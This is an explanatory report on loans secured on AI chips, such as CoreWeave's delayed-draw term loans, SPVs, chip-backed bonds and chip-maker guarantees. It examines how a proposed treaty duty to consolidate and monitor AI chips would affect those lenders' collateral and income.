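# Loans secured on AI chips, and what mandatory chip consolidation would do to the lenders

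## What are chip-backed loans, and what is mandatory chip consolidation?

In a chip-backed loan, the borrower pledges AI chips as security, usually along with the contracts under which customers rent them. Most of the chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors that companies use to train and run AI models. Mandatory chip consolidation is a legal duty to place AI chips in declared, monitored facilities. Depending on the rule, owners might keep their chips where they are, move them, accept limits on their use, switch them off, sell them to the state or destroy them.

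Loans secured on AI chips total tens of billions of dollars. Mandatory chip consolidation is only a proposal, found chiefly in a 2025 draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI far smarter than humans. The draft covers the same kind of chips that lenders have taken as security, so it could affect the loans if governments ever signed something like it.

### Borrowing to buy chips

A neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, has to buy the chips before it can earn anything from them. In May 2026, a subsidiary of CoreWeave, a prominent neocloud, arranged to borrow up to $3.1 billion. CoreWeave (2026) stated in a securities filing that the money was mainly for equipment, including GPU servers, that it needed to fulfill certain contracts customers had already signed.

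Much larger companies borrow too. The five biggest cloud companies, or hyperscalers (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), paid for most of their investment out of operating cash flow through 2024. They spent about $380 billion on capital projects in 2025 and were on course to spend roughly double that in 2026, according to *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, an article by Stefan Hepp of Chicago Booth. In January 2026, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, predicted that investment on this scale would exceed firms' cash flow and lead them to borrow, with private credit (loans from investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets) playing a fast-growing part (BIS 2026).

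Suppose a neocloud buys $1,000 million of chips with $200 million of its own money and $800 million borrowed at 8 percent, repaid in five equal yearly payments of about $200 million. The chips are the collateral, the property pledged for the debt, and the lender's legal claim on them is a lien. As with a mortgage, if the borrower stops paying, the lender takes the chips and sells them. But Chicago Booth points out that most houses hold their value for decades, while faster GPUs displace the old ones every two or three years and nobody yet knows what a used one is worth.

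The lien gives the lender first claim on the money from that sale. Suppose the neocloud fails after two payments, when it still owes roughly $516 million, and the chips sell for $400 million (another invented figure). The lender with the lien gets all $400 million and has to claim the remaining $116 million alongside the borrower's other creditors. An unsecured lender, who holds only the borrower's general promise to pay, has to claim its whole loan that way and gets nothing from the chips.

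CoreWeave borrowed with and without collateral within a few weeks in 2026, which gives a rough idea of how much security lowers the interest rate. In March it closed an $8.5 billion loan secured on computing equipment and a customer contract, the first such loan to earn an investment-grade rating, according to Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised on both deals (*Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on Landmark $8.5B Financing Facility*, 2026). The floating-rate part costs 2.25 percentage points over SOFR, a benchmark for overnight borrowing in dollars, as CoreWeave reported with its first-quarter results. In April the company offered $2.75 billion of unsecured notes at 9.75 percent (Kirkland & Ellis, 2026). The two rates would be equal only if SOFR were 7.5 percent. Not all of the gap is due to the lien on the equipment, since the secured lenders also have a claim on a particular customer's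 contract, and their rate floats while the rate on the notes is fixed. Still, the secured lenders accepted the lower rate on a non-recourse loan, which means that they cannot turn to the parent company if the income and the collateral fall short.

### Borrowers with other income, and borrowers without

Microsoft could lose the use of every AI chip it owns and still have software revenue to pay its bondholders. Chicago Booth puts the hyperscalers' senior unsecured bonds at about $520 billion, compared with about $35 billion that specialist computing providers have borrowed directly against GPUs and other assets. The smaller sum is more exposed to a loss of chip income because a neocloud has almost no other business. In the invented loan, the $200 million a year has to come from chip rental.

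Some borrowing falls in between. Large technology companies also raise money through separate legal entities that own the equipment and owe the debt. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* calls this "shadow borrowing" because the obligations mostly stay off the companies' balance sheets. AI developers have done something similar. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company created only to hold the assets and the debt, to raise $35 billion for computing capacity for Anthropic. The SPV buys chips, leases them to Anthropic and repays its lenders from the lease payments. If the payments stop, the SPV sells the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, has promised to cover any shortfall. A lender to a vehicle like this depends on one company's willingness and ability to keep making lease payments, whatever other income that company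 may have.

Lenders sometimes count on rent that no customer has yet promised. In August 2026, CoreWeave announced a loan of about five years, but the underlying customer contracts average about three. Repayment over the remaining two years or so depends on someone renting the chips at a decent price when they are no longer new.

### Why a halt would start with the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. The institute's researchers think that AI much smarter than humans, built with anything like today's methods, could wipe out humanity, and they want governments to forbid its development until somebody knows how to do it safely. The draft would limit the computation used to train AI systems. Scher and colleagues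 would rather limit what the systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before a company trains them. Computation on the scale they want to restrict requires chips that are expensive, specialized and fairly easy to count.

Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs to train, but then run on only a few. Anyone can copy a finished model, and no one knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. If states want to stop a dangerous model, the practical time to do it is during training, while the model still needs an enormous building full of chips.

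The chips would be gathered as well as counted because inspectors have to know where a chip is before they can check what it is doing, and today's chips are not secure enough for one great power to trust remote readings from another's. Scher and colleagues think that adequate on-chip mechanisms are two to five years of development away, and that until then gathering the chips is the only feasible option short of destroying them. Another of their reasons, which may worry lenders more, is that other states can more easily disable chips kept in a few known places if a government breaks the agreement.

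### What the 2025 draft would require

The United States and China would lead the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would coordinate the inspections and rule on requests. Four of the articles deal directly with chips and what their owners may do with them.

Under Article IV, states would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The limit for further training of existing models would be lower, at 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval and on-site inspectors. Running existing models for customers would remain legal, which matters to anyone whose income comes from renting out chips.

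The consolidation duty in Article V applies to every "covered chip cluster", meaning a set of chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, share a fast connection or work together on a job. The threshold of 16 comes from the training limits. Sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. At that rate they need a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24, so someone trying to break the limits with a cluster this small would make little progress.

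Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, the $1 billion in the hypothetical loan would buy about 32,000 of them, or 2,000 times the threshold. Banks and credit funds are unlikely to make chip-backed loans small enough for the chips to be exempt.

Within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, each state would have to locate all such clusters, bring them into declared facilities and hand over a register with locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. Owners could not split up a cluster to get under the line. Several further rules in the article concern chips that move or wear out:

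- States must give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, at home or abroad, and the Technical Body must approve it first. Emergency moves for safety or security are the exception.
- Broken, surplus or decommissioned chips count as working chips until the Technical Body has certified their destruction.
- Nobody may salvage or resell components from such hardware without the Technical Body's express permission.

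*Production and sale (Article VI).* Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Sales within and between participating states would have a presumption of approval, and sales to anyone outside the agreement would have a presumption of denial. The Executive Council could also cap the number of AI chips made worldwide each year.

Under Article VII, owners would accept continuous checks on what their chips are doing, which might involve inspectors, cameras, measurements of power draw and devices for switching chips off remotely. The Technical Body could restrict the speed of the chips or of the connections between them, so that they can run models but not easily train them. If it concluded that no available method gave enough assurance about a set of chips, the owner would have to power them off, and inspectors would confirm that they stay off. Barnett treats this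 as a last resort and acknowledges that it would sacrifice all the economic benefit of running AI on those chips.

The draft does not require governments to take ownership of any chips. Scher and colleagues expect large data centers to stay where they are, in private hands, with monitoring added. Those with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents would be monitored from the first day, and most could keep operating during the process. The chips behind the invented loan would be in this group if they were all at one site. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100-equivalents would move into larger facilities, and their owners would use them over the internet, much as cloud customers already do. The timetable is a little unclear for the smallest clusters, which few lenders will have money in. Article V allows 120 days for everything, while an appendix allows up to two years to find clusters of between 16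 and 100 H100-equivalents.

Under the plan in the appendix, governments would also compensate owners who come forward, either by buying their chips or by subsidizing electricity in the monitored facilities. For the United States, Scher and colleagues mention eminent domain, which lets the government take private property if it pays for it. They concede that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but think the danger justifies those costs.

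The withdrawal clause, which is outside these articles, could lead to the destruction of pledged chips. A state that withdraws from the agreement must give 12 months' notice and, within that time, either send its covered clusters to a place abroad that the Executive Council approves or permanently disable them.

### Gentler ways to gather chips

Other proposals rely more on inducements. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest tax incentives or help with infrastructure for universities and start-ups that move their few chips into large data centers. Barnett would have governments limit direct sales of AI chips to small buyers and steer them toward renting from the cloud. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would use access to chips as the inducement. Companies that refuse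 oversight could not build up large stocks of the most advanced chips, and countries without certified regulation could not import them. These measures mostly govern who may buy chips in the future. They would leave an existing loan in force, though they might reduce the number of buyers for its collateral.

No government has adopted the draft agreement or the gentler schemes for gathering chips. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will did not exist, and in August 2026 Barnett still thought world leaders were unlikely to accept such intrusive verification. The mood has shifted somewhat. At the United Nations that September, leaders called for pacing and coordination in AI development. In *Statement*, published on September 24 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls but asked for practical solutions. A day earlier, in *Governments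 Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) was still urging governments to act.

A lender first needs to know whether any such rule would take away its collateral, the income that repays the loan, or both. If a neocloud can keep running old models for paying customers, but its lender can no longer move or sell the chips without permission, the income continues and the collateral is worth less. If the chips sit powered off in a building that the borrower still owns, the lien is intact but no rent comes in to meet the $200 million due that year. If the state destroys the chips or switches them off permanently, the lender loses both the collateral and the income.

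## How does a loan secured on AI chips work?

CoreWeave files its larger loan agreements with the US securities regulator, so outsiders can read them. Its chip-backed loans are delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs), which have a fixed maximum size. The borrower takes the money in instalments as it buys equipment, then repays on a schedule. CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026) contains the terms of DDTL 5.0, a loan of up to $3.1 billion that it arranged in May 2026. CoreWeave redacted the customers' names and some of the figures before filing the agreement, but left in the rules on who gets paid and when.

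### The customer contract and the SPV

A chip-backed loan normally starts with a customer contract. The neocloud agrees to supply computing capacity for several years, usually on take-or-pay terms, which means the customer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. These terms give the neocloud less protection if it fails to deliver, because the customer may then have grounds to end the contract.

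Two contracts back DDTL 5.0, both with what CoreWeave called "large, non-investment grade customers", meaning companies that rating agencies think have a fairly high risk of default. An SPV, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, LLC, holds the contracts, owns the chips, receives the rent and owes the debt.

The SPV must be run separately from its parent, with its own books, bank accounts and invoices. It must stay out of other lines of business and have at least one independent manager whom the lenders have approved. These requirements are mostly there in case CoreWeave itself goes bankrupt. The lenders would then want the SPV to stay out of the proceedings, with its chips running and its customers still paying.

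The lien covers nearly everything the SPV owns, including the customer contracts and the bank accounts. The lenders also have a pledge over the ownership of the SPV. After a default, they could therefore sell the chips or take over the SPV and keep collecting rent. Taking over the SPV is probably better as long as the customers stay, but the lenders would need someone to run the data centers. CoreWeave currently manages the SPV under a separate services agreement.

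### Drawing the money and buying the chips

The SPV could draw the loan until September 30, 2026 at the latest, and paid a fee of 0.5 percent a year on the undrawn amount. For each draw, it had to give five business days' notice, list the servers it was buying, and calculate the contract income they should bring in.

The lenders would advance at most 71.42 percent of the equipment's cost, plus fees. At that ratio, ignoring fees, a $3.1 billion loan would help buy about $4.3 billion of equipment, and the CoreWeave group would have to find the other $1.2 billion. The invented loan covers a slightly larger share, 80 percent of the chips' cost.

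Chips in a warehouse earn nothing, so the lenders also wanted to see that the servers were nearly ready for work. In general, before the SPV could draw money for a batch:

- it had to own the servers, or be about to;
- the servers had to be at the data center or close by;
- the power had to be on in the halls where they were going, with enough electricity under contract to last as long as the customer contract;
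- the insurance had to be in force.

For some of the later draws, the customer also had to confirm in writing that it had accepted the finished clusters.

The SPV can buy servers from its parent, CoreWeave, as well as from manufacturers. This lets CoreWeave order the equipment first and recover much of the cost when the loan comes through. CoreWeave can't have used the servers for more than six months, and the price of used servers has to allow for depreciation.

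Within 60 days of each draw, the SPV gives the lenders the serial numbers of the new racks. This list is similar to the register that governments would have to compile under the 2025 draft agreement.

### Where the rent goes

Customers' payments go into a single account, and the lenders' agent has the right to take control of it if things go wrong. Until then, the SPV pays the money out in a fixed order, most of it once a month:

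1. Operating costs due within the next 60 days, such as data center rent, electricity and insurance.
2. The fees and expenses of the banks that administer the loan.
3. Interest.
4. Scheduled repayments of principal.
5. A cash reserve equal to the next three months' interest plus the next month's principal.
6. A locked account, but only while a customer contract is in such serious breach that one side could terminate it.
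7. Other costs, including CoreWeave's fee for managing the SPV.
8. Whatever is left, which can go to CoreWeave if the SPV is not in default, has made its payments and has a full reserve.

The electricity company is paid before the lenders, because the rent would soon stop without electricity. CoreWeave, the parent company, is paid last. If rent falls a little, CoreWeave loses some of its profit, but the lenders are still paid in full.

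The interest rate on DDTL 5.0 is SOFR plus 4.5 percentage points. Because SOFR varies, the SPV must use interest-rate swaps or similar contracts to hedge at least 95 percent of the debt it expects to owe. It repays principal monthly after the drawing period ends, and any remaining balance is due on November 15, 2031.

If the SPV sells equipment, collects on an insurance policy or wins damages from a customer, the proceeds go into a different account from the rent, and above certain thresholds they have to go toward repaying the loan early. The SPV may dispose of worn-out or surplus property in the ordinary course of business, but this permission doesn't cover GPU servers.

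### The example loan, year by year

The invented loan is simpler than CoreWeave's, with one payment a year and a fixed rate of 8 percent. The payment that clears $800 million in five equal instalments is

800 × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻⁵) ≈ $200 million.

In the first year $64 million of this is interest, and the remaining $136 million reduces the debt. The interest falls as the debt shrinks, so more of each payment goes to principal. The last column of the table shows the chips' value under the depreciation method in CoreWeave's agreement, which writes off an equal part of their cost each year for six years.

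| Year | Interest ($m) | Principal ($m) | Debt at year-end ($m) | Book value of chips ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 136 | 664 | 833 |
| 2 | 53 | 147 | 516 | 667 |
| 3 | 41 | 159 | 357 | 500 |
| 4 | 29 | 172 | 186 | 333 |
| 5 | 15 | 186 | 0 | 167 |

The loan-to-value ratio, which is the debt divided by what the collateral would sell for, starts at 80 percent. If the chips sold for their book value, the ratio would be 77 percent after two years and 56 percent after four. But book value is an accounting assumption, and a buyer might offer far less.

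Suppose the customer contract brings in $280 million a year after operating costs. The debt service coverage ratio is the cash available in a period divided by the interest and principal due, so here it is 280 ÷ 200, or 1.40. That income could fall by 28 percent and still cover the debt payments.

The borrower's cushion is thinner than it looks if operating costs are fixed. Suppose the customer pays $400 million a year, running the chips costs $120 million, and loan payments take $200 million. That leaves $80 million of spare cash, which a 20 percent drop in the customer's payments would wipe out.

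A complete stop in rent would be much worse. If payments are spread evenly over the months, CoreWeave's formula gives a cash reserve of about $27 million in the first year, and debt payments are about $17 million a month. Without rent, the reserve would last roughly seven weeks, or less if the SPV also had to pay for electricity and space.

### Covenants, default and recourse

A covenant is a promise to the lender that goes beyond making the payments. DDTL 5.0 has two financial covenants. The SPV has to keep its cash reserve full and keep its coverage ratio at 1.35 or higher, measured every month over the previous three months. The ratio leaves out any lump sum due at maturity, so an SPV could pass every test and still be unable to make a large final payment.

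Under a covenant like this, the borrower in the example would need income of about $270 million to keep its coverage at 1.35. A 4 percent drop from $280 million would breach the covenant, even though the borrower could still comfortably pay its $200 million. Lenders want this early warning so that they can negotiate while the SPV still has cash.

After a breach, CoreWeave can make up the shortfall by putting new money into the SPV. Until the time allowed for this runs out, the lenders can't demand full repayment or seize the chips or anything else because of the breach. After an initial period, CoreWeave can make up a shortfall this way in no more than three of any four months.

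Losing a customer contract is more serious, because the SPV is in default if either of its two contracts ends early. If a contract is suspended "for any reason", which could presumably include a government order, the SPV has 90 days to replace it with a similar contract from a comparable customer. Neither financial covenant depends on the resale price of the chips. If used GPUs lost half their value in a month, the SPV would still comply with both covenants as long as its customers kept paying.

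After a default, lenders holding more than half of the debt can accelerate the loan, making all of it due at once. Acceleration is automatic if the SPV goes bankrupt. Overdue amounts carry an extra 2 percentage points of interest, and acceleration in the loan's second year adds a charge of 2 percent of the principal. In the example, the borrower owes $664 million at the start of that year, so the charge would be about $13 million.

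Trouble can also spread between loans through a cross-default clause, under which a default on one debt counts as a default on another. The clause in DDTL 5.0 covers only large debts of the SPV, its subsidiaries and its immediate owner, and excludes CoreWeave's other borrowing. But CoreWeave guarantees the loan, and certain events that affect it as guarantor also count as defaults.

The guarantee lets the lenders claim repayment from the parent, CoreWeave. CoreWeave also guaranteed DDTL 3.0, but not DDTL 4.0. Such a guarantee helps lenders if one customer fails, because CoreWeave can pay them with income from its other customers. It would help less if a new rule cut the income from every AI chip in the country, because CoreWeave would be short of money at the same time as the SPV.

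Lenders and borrowers can also change the terms. CoreWeave's second DDTL dates from May 16, 2024, according to BamSEC, a database of company filings. By the end of September 2025, the parties had reached CoreWeave's *Fifth Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2025). One of the earlier amendments came with a limited waiver, in which lenders agree not to enforce part of the contract. Five amendments in about 16 months suggest that a covenant breach usually leads to negotiation, at least while lenders think the business is sound.

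The terms can be specific to one customer. CoreWeave took out DDTL 3.0 to supply OpenAI, and the loan includes a test of whether that contract is performing as promised. CoreWeave's *First Amendment to Credit Agreement and Parent Guarantee and Pledge Agreement* (2026) revised the test so that, from February 2026, the amounts CoreWeave bills or receives under the contract, plus any money its owner puts in, must total at least 85 percent of the projections. The test compares bills from months 1 to 3 with cash projected for months 13 to 15, so OpenAI apparently pays about a year after being billed. That delay would also explain why the coverage test of 1.40 starts only in October 2027.

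### Customers first, chips second

CoreWeave's first DDTL, in 2023, was for $2.3 billion, and the second, in 2024, was for about $7.5 billion. Four more have followed.

| Facility | Size | Date | Rating | Interest | Maturity | Contracts behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDTL 3.0 | $2.6 billion | July 2025 | — | SOFR + 4.00% | August 2030 | OpenAI |
| DDTL 4.0 | $8.5 billion | March 2026 | A3 / A (low) | SOFR + 2.25%, or about 5.9% fixed | March 2032 | Reportedly Meta |
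| DDTL 5.0 | $3.1 billion | May 2026 | Ba2 / BB+ | SOFR + 4.50% | November 2031 | Two large customers rated below investment grade |
| DDTL 5.5 | $2.6 billion | August 2026 | — | — | About five years | Contracts averaging about three years |

The rate and maturity of DDTL 3.0 come from Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave*, a business news report, and those of DDTL 4.0 come from CoreWeave itself. The ratings for DDTL 5.0 come from Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that represented the lead banks.

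CoreWeave signed DDTL 4.0 and DDTL 5.0 less than two months apart. Both loans are for the same kind of equipment, and in both an SPV owes the debt. But DDTL 5.0 has twice the interest margin, and Moody's rates it five steps lower. On an $800 million loan, the extra 2.25 percentage points would cost $18 million in the first year.

The customers are a much better explanation for the gap than the parent's guarantee, which only the weaker loan has. The contracts behind DDTL 4.0 are with Meta and are worth at least $19 billion, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). That's more than twice the size of the loan, although CoreWeave also has to pay its operating costs and interest out of it. Meta's advertising business is large enough to pay its computing bills even if its AI projects disappoint. The customers behind DDTL 5.0 are more likely to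 run out of money.

Two loans are weak evidence, and these two differ in other ways. According to Latham & Watkins, DDTL 5.0 was the first loan of its kind that banks sold to a broad public market of investors, who can trade it among themselves. But investors generally accept a lower rate on a loan they can easily sell, so this difference probably narrowed the gap.

Lenders also have good reason to look at the customer first. In the example, the lender expects to collect about $1,000 million from the contract over five years, and if everything goes well it never has to repossess the chips. If the customer fails, the lender gets a building full of used chips that lose value every month, and it must find a buyer or a new tenant, quite possibly when other neoclouds are trying to do the same.

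The chips still matter to the lenders, who limit the loan to a share of the equipment's cost, insist on a first lien, collect serial numbers and require insurance. The chips matter more toward the end of some loans. *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $2.6 Billion Loan Facility*, from the borrower's lawyers at Kirkland & Ellis, notes that the customer contracts behind earlier facilities lasted until the debt matured. The contracts behind DDTL 5.5 end, on average, about two years before the debt matures.

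Suppose the contract in the example also ended after three years. The borrower would still owe $357 million, or 45 percent of what it had borrowed, and would need to renew the contract or find new customers for three-year-old chips. If the new rent brought in only half as much after costs, or $140 million a year, the borrower would be about $60 million short of its loan payments in each of the last two years. CoreWeave presents the lenders' willingness to take this risk as a sign of confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's GPUs, but as a borrower it has an interest in saying so. Lenders may also have accepted weaker terms because they were competing for deals.

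### Leases that are due in all circumstances

In a typical chip lease, an SPV buys the chips and leases them to a single company, which runs them itself and pays a fixed rent. SpaceX, which took over the AI developer xAI in 2026, has a lease with a "hell or high water" clause, which requires the tenant to pay in all circumstances, even if the chips break down, become obsolete or sit idle.

A hell-or-high-water lease is stronger than an ordinary take-or-pay contract. A neocloud's customer is buying a service and can leave if the service is bad enough. A tenant with a hell-or-high-water lease has already received the chips it's paying for, so it must keep paying even if they don't work. US commercial law generally supports such terms. Under Article 2A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a business that leases equipment through a financing company can't go back on its promise to pay once it has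 accepted the equipment.

The tenant usually also pays for electricity and maintenance, so no operating costs have to be paid before the lender. If a company leased the chips in the example for $210 million a year on these terms, coverage would be only 1.05. A lender might still prefer this to coverage of 1.40 from a service contract with a less creditworthy customer. But repayment would depend almost entirely on the tenant's finances, because the clause obliges the tenant to pay but doesn't guarantee that it can.

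### Bonds backed by chips

An asset-backed security (ABS) is a bond repaid from the income of a defined pool of assets, in this case chips and their rental contracts. The chips' owner sells them and the contracts to an SPV, which pays for them by selling bonds to investors. A servicing company collects the rent and passes it on.

Usually the SPV sells several classes of bonds, and senior classes get paid before junior ones. Suppose it raised the $800 million in the example by selling $600 million of senior bonds and $200 million of junior bonds. If the pool fell $150 million short of repaying the principal, the junior investors would lose $150 million and the senior investors would lose nothing. If it fell $300 million short, the junior investors would lose their entire $200 million and the senior investors would lose $100 million. The senior bonds are safer, so they pay less interest.

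A pool with many customers can withstand the failure of one or two better than a loan like DDTL 3.0, which relies on OpenAI. Pooling gives much less protection against an event that affects all the customers at once. If a government ordered every large cluster to power down, payments on a hundred rental contracts might stop on the same day.

Bonds are also harder to renegotiate. The lenders on a DDTL are often a group of banks and funds that know the borrower, and a majority of them can approve many changes. An ABS may have investors around the world, some of whom bought only the senior class and would benefit from a quick sale of the chips. The junior investors would rather wait and hope that rents recover.

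### Guarantees from chip makers

A chip maker can make a loan safer by offering a residual value guarantee, which is a promise that its used chips will be worth at least a stated sum on a certain date. If the chips sell for less, the chip maker pays the difference.

Suppose the maker of the chips in the example guarantees that they will sell for at least $300 million at the end of the third year, when the borrower still owes $357 million. If the borrower defaults then and the chips sell for $180 million, the maker pays the $120 million difference, which cuts the lender's loss from $177 million to $57 million. If the chips sell for $320 million, the maker pays nothing. Broadcom's promise to the lenders financing Anthropic's chips works similarly.

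A capacity guarantee supports the rent instead of the resale price. The chip maker agrees to rent computing capacity that the neocloud can't sell to anyone else. In September 2025, CoreWeave announced such a guarantee from Nvidia, initially worth $6.3 billion, which requires Nvidia to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032. In the example, if the customer left and new tenants brought in only $140 million a year after costs, another $60 million from the chip maker for the unsold capacity would be just about enough to keep the loan current.

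Chip makers offer these guarantees because neoclouds that can borrow cheaply buy more chips. They also know better than most lenders how quickly the next generation of chips will make the present one obsolete. The weakness of the guarantees is that used chips are likely to be cheap, and capacity hard to rent out, when demand for computing has collapsed, and the chip maker will probably be selling fewer new chips then too. The 2025 draft agreement could produce the same combination by law, since it would allow governments to cap the number of new AI chips and restrict what owners can do with old ones.

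## How much is owed, and who would bear the losses?

Published figures for AI debt range from tens of billions of dollars to several trillion, mainly because they count different things. Borrowers and their financiers have disclosed at most about $62 billion in chip-backed loans. Private credit funds, and the pension plans and insurers that invest in them, would probably take many of the first losses on these loans, while banks would be better protected.

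### From all AI debt down to chip-backed loans

The broadest count comes from the US Federal Reserve, which first included a section on data center borrowing in its Financial Stability Report in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, about five times as much as in all of 2023. The Fed estimates that over $1.1 trillion of public debt is still outstanding. It says private credit deals make the total harder to measure, so this figure probably leaves out a good deal of chip-backed lending.

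Data center debt is a smaller category. Chicago Booth estimates about $250 billion of project and data center finance, typically tied to particular buildings and the rent from their tenants, and another $60 billion or so of infrastructure and asset-backed securities. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that computing equipment makes up three-quarters of the cost of a new data center. But developers sometimes finance the building and the equipment separately, so a data center lender may not have a lien on the chips inside. The lender could still lose money if a tenant whose chips were switched off stopped paying rent.

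Neocloud debt is smaller still. Chicago Booth attributes $35 billion to specialist computing providers, but that figure covers only borrowing secured on GPUs and other assets. Adding CoreWeave's unsecured notes from April 2026 would bring it to nearly $38 billion, and the true total is probably much higher because neoclouds have other unsecured debt.

For loans secured on chips, the best available method is to add up the ones that companies have announced. CoreWeave's six DDTLs come to

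2.3 + 7.5 + 2.6 + 8.5 + 3.1 + 2.6 = $26.6 billion.

The SPV that buys chips for Anthropic adds $35 billion, bringing the total for chip-backed loans to $61.6 billion. (The $35 billion for specialist computing providers is a separate amount that happens to match.) The neocloud total is smaller because it excludes the SPV, since Anthropic is an AI developer and its business isn't renting out chips.

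The sum overstates the debt in one way, because it uses each loan's maximum size and ignores repayments. If CoreWeave's three oldest loans had followed the example loan's repayment schedule, they would have shrunk from $12.4 billion to about $8 billion by now. The real reduction may be smaller, since repayments on a DDTL generally start only after the drawing period ends.

The total also leaves out SpaceX's chip lease, bonds backed by chips, loans to other neoclouds such as Nebius, and any unannounced private loans. Replacing CoreWeave's $26.6 billion with Chicago Booth's estimate for all specialist providers would raise the total to about $70 billion, although some of that borrowing is secured on assets other than chips.

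About four-fifths of the $61.6 billion dates from 2026, so most of these lenders have been repaid little of their principal. Their potential losses from a consolidation rule would therefore be largest if it took effect soon.

### Commitments that don't count as debt

One common way for a large technology company to keep debt off its balance sheet is to set up an SPV with investors to build a data center. The company takes a minority stake and signs a long lease, which lets the SPV borrow from private credit funds and other institutions. As BIS points out, the company swaps a large upfront investment for years of operating expenses. Such arrangements and long-term debt are paying for a rising share of AI investment, according to *Building AI on credit* (Eren, 2026), a BIS bulletin published in October.

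The Fed counted more than $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at seven companies: Alphabet, Amazon, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. More than $1 trillion of this is leases that haven't started, and more than $2 trillion is take-or-pay contracts and residual value guarantees. Chicago Booth cites a lower figure for leases, $675 billion from the rating agency S&P, but it covers only the hyperscalers.

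The $3 trillion is an upper limit, because it includes payments due many years from now at their full value and guarantees that may never cost anything. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) rebuilt the number from the seven companies' filings in *How to Read an AI Headline* and found that most of it consists of the companies' own leases and orders. Guarantees for other companies make up about 4 percent, which would be roughly $120 billion. Nvidia's largest guarantee, of up to $105 billion, supports a data center campus in Ohio. Nvidia would have to pay if a tenant became insolvent or failed to make up missed payments, and the guaranteed amount shrinks over 20 years.

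Adding the $3 trillion to the $1.1 trillion of public debt would count some money twice. For example, CoreWeave's SPV expects to repay its $8.5 billion loan with the income from Meta's contract with CoreWeave, so much of the same money would appear in both Meta's commitments and the SPV's debt.

### Who holds the debt

Bond funds, insurers and pension funds hold most of the debt of borrowers that have plenty of other income, such as the hyperscalers. The hyperscalers issued about $120 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, and they passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026. Borrowing for advanced computing now makes up about 31 percent of new investment-grade bonds from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. An ordinary bond fund may therefore hold a lot of AI debt without having set out to buy it.

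These investors are less likely to lose their principal. Chicago Booth expects that in a sell-off, the bonds of the strongest companies would fall in price before there was any serious risk of default. The same would probably be true after a halt to advanced AI. But the hyperscalers aren't equally safe. BIS found that the cost of insuring their debt against default had risen most for those with lower credit ratings.

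Debt owed by borrowers with little other income tends to end up with other investors. According to the Fed, the riskier slices of data center debt belong to high-yield bond funds, life insurers, business development companies (investment funds that lend mainly to smaller businesses) and other private-debt vehicles.

*Private credit funds.* Aldasoro and colleagues found that private credit funds had more than $200 billion of loans outstanding to AI-related companies, almost 8 percent of all private credit loans. In 2025 the funds made over $40 billion of such loans, about 4 percent of that year's lending. About a fifth of funds had lent to at least one of these companies, and AI made up only about 5 percent of the average fund's loans.

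Very little of this $200 billion can be identified as chip-backed. Aldasoro and colleagues used a commercial database's categories for AI, "big data" and cloud technology, which include many companies that own no AI chips. Collateral secured 46 percent of the loans, but it could have been anything from office equipment to patents. The average interest margin was 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.1 for other private credit loans, so lenders don't seem to have regarded AI companies as unusually risky. CoreWeave's recent DDTLs have lower margins than either average.

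A fund's investors bear its losses. Chicago Booth expects pension plans, endowments and private-equity-owned insurers to bear most of the permanent losses from a severe fall in AI credit. Traditional insurers and pension funds that bought senior asset-backed securities should lose less, though the market value of their holdings could fall sharply. Retail investors also supply about 13 percent of private credit assets, up from almost nothing a decade ago, according to Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks' Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026).

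The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI finance by the Fed's count, which is much broader than the $62 billion of chip-backed loans. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the count covers large technology companies, data center developers, SPVs, private credit vehicles and utilities, so it could include a loan to an electricity company. Banks also arrange many loans that they don't keep, such as CoreWeave's DDTL 5.0, which they sold to investors. When they do keep a share, it tends to be senior debt.

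A chip maker that guarantees a loan can lose money on it without having lent anything. In the Anthropic deal, the senior noteholders rely on Broadcom's guarantee, while the junior noteholders rely on what the chips would sell for.

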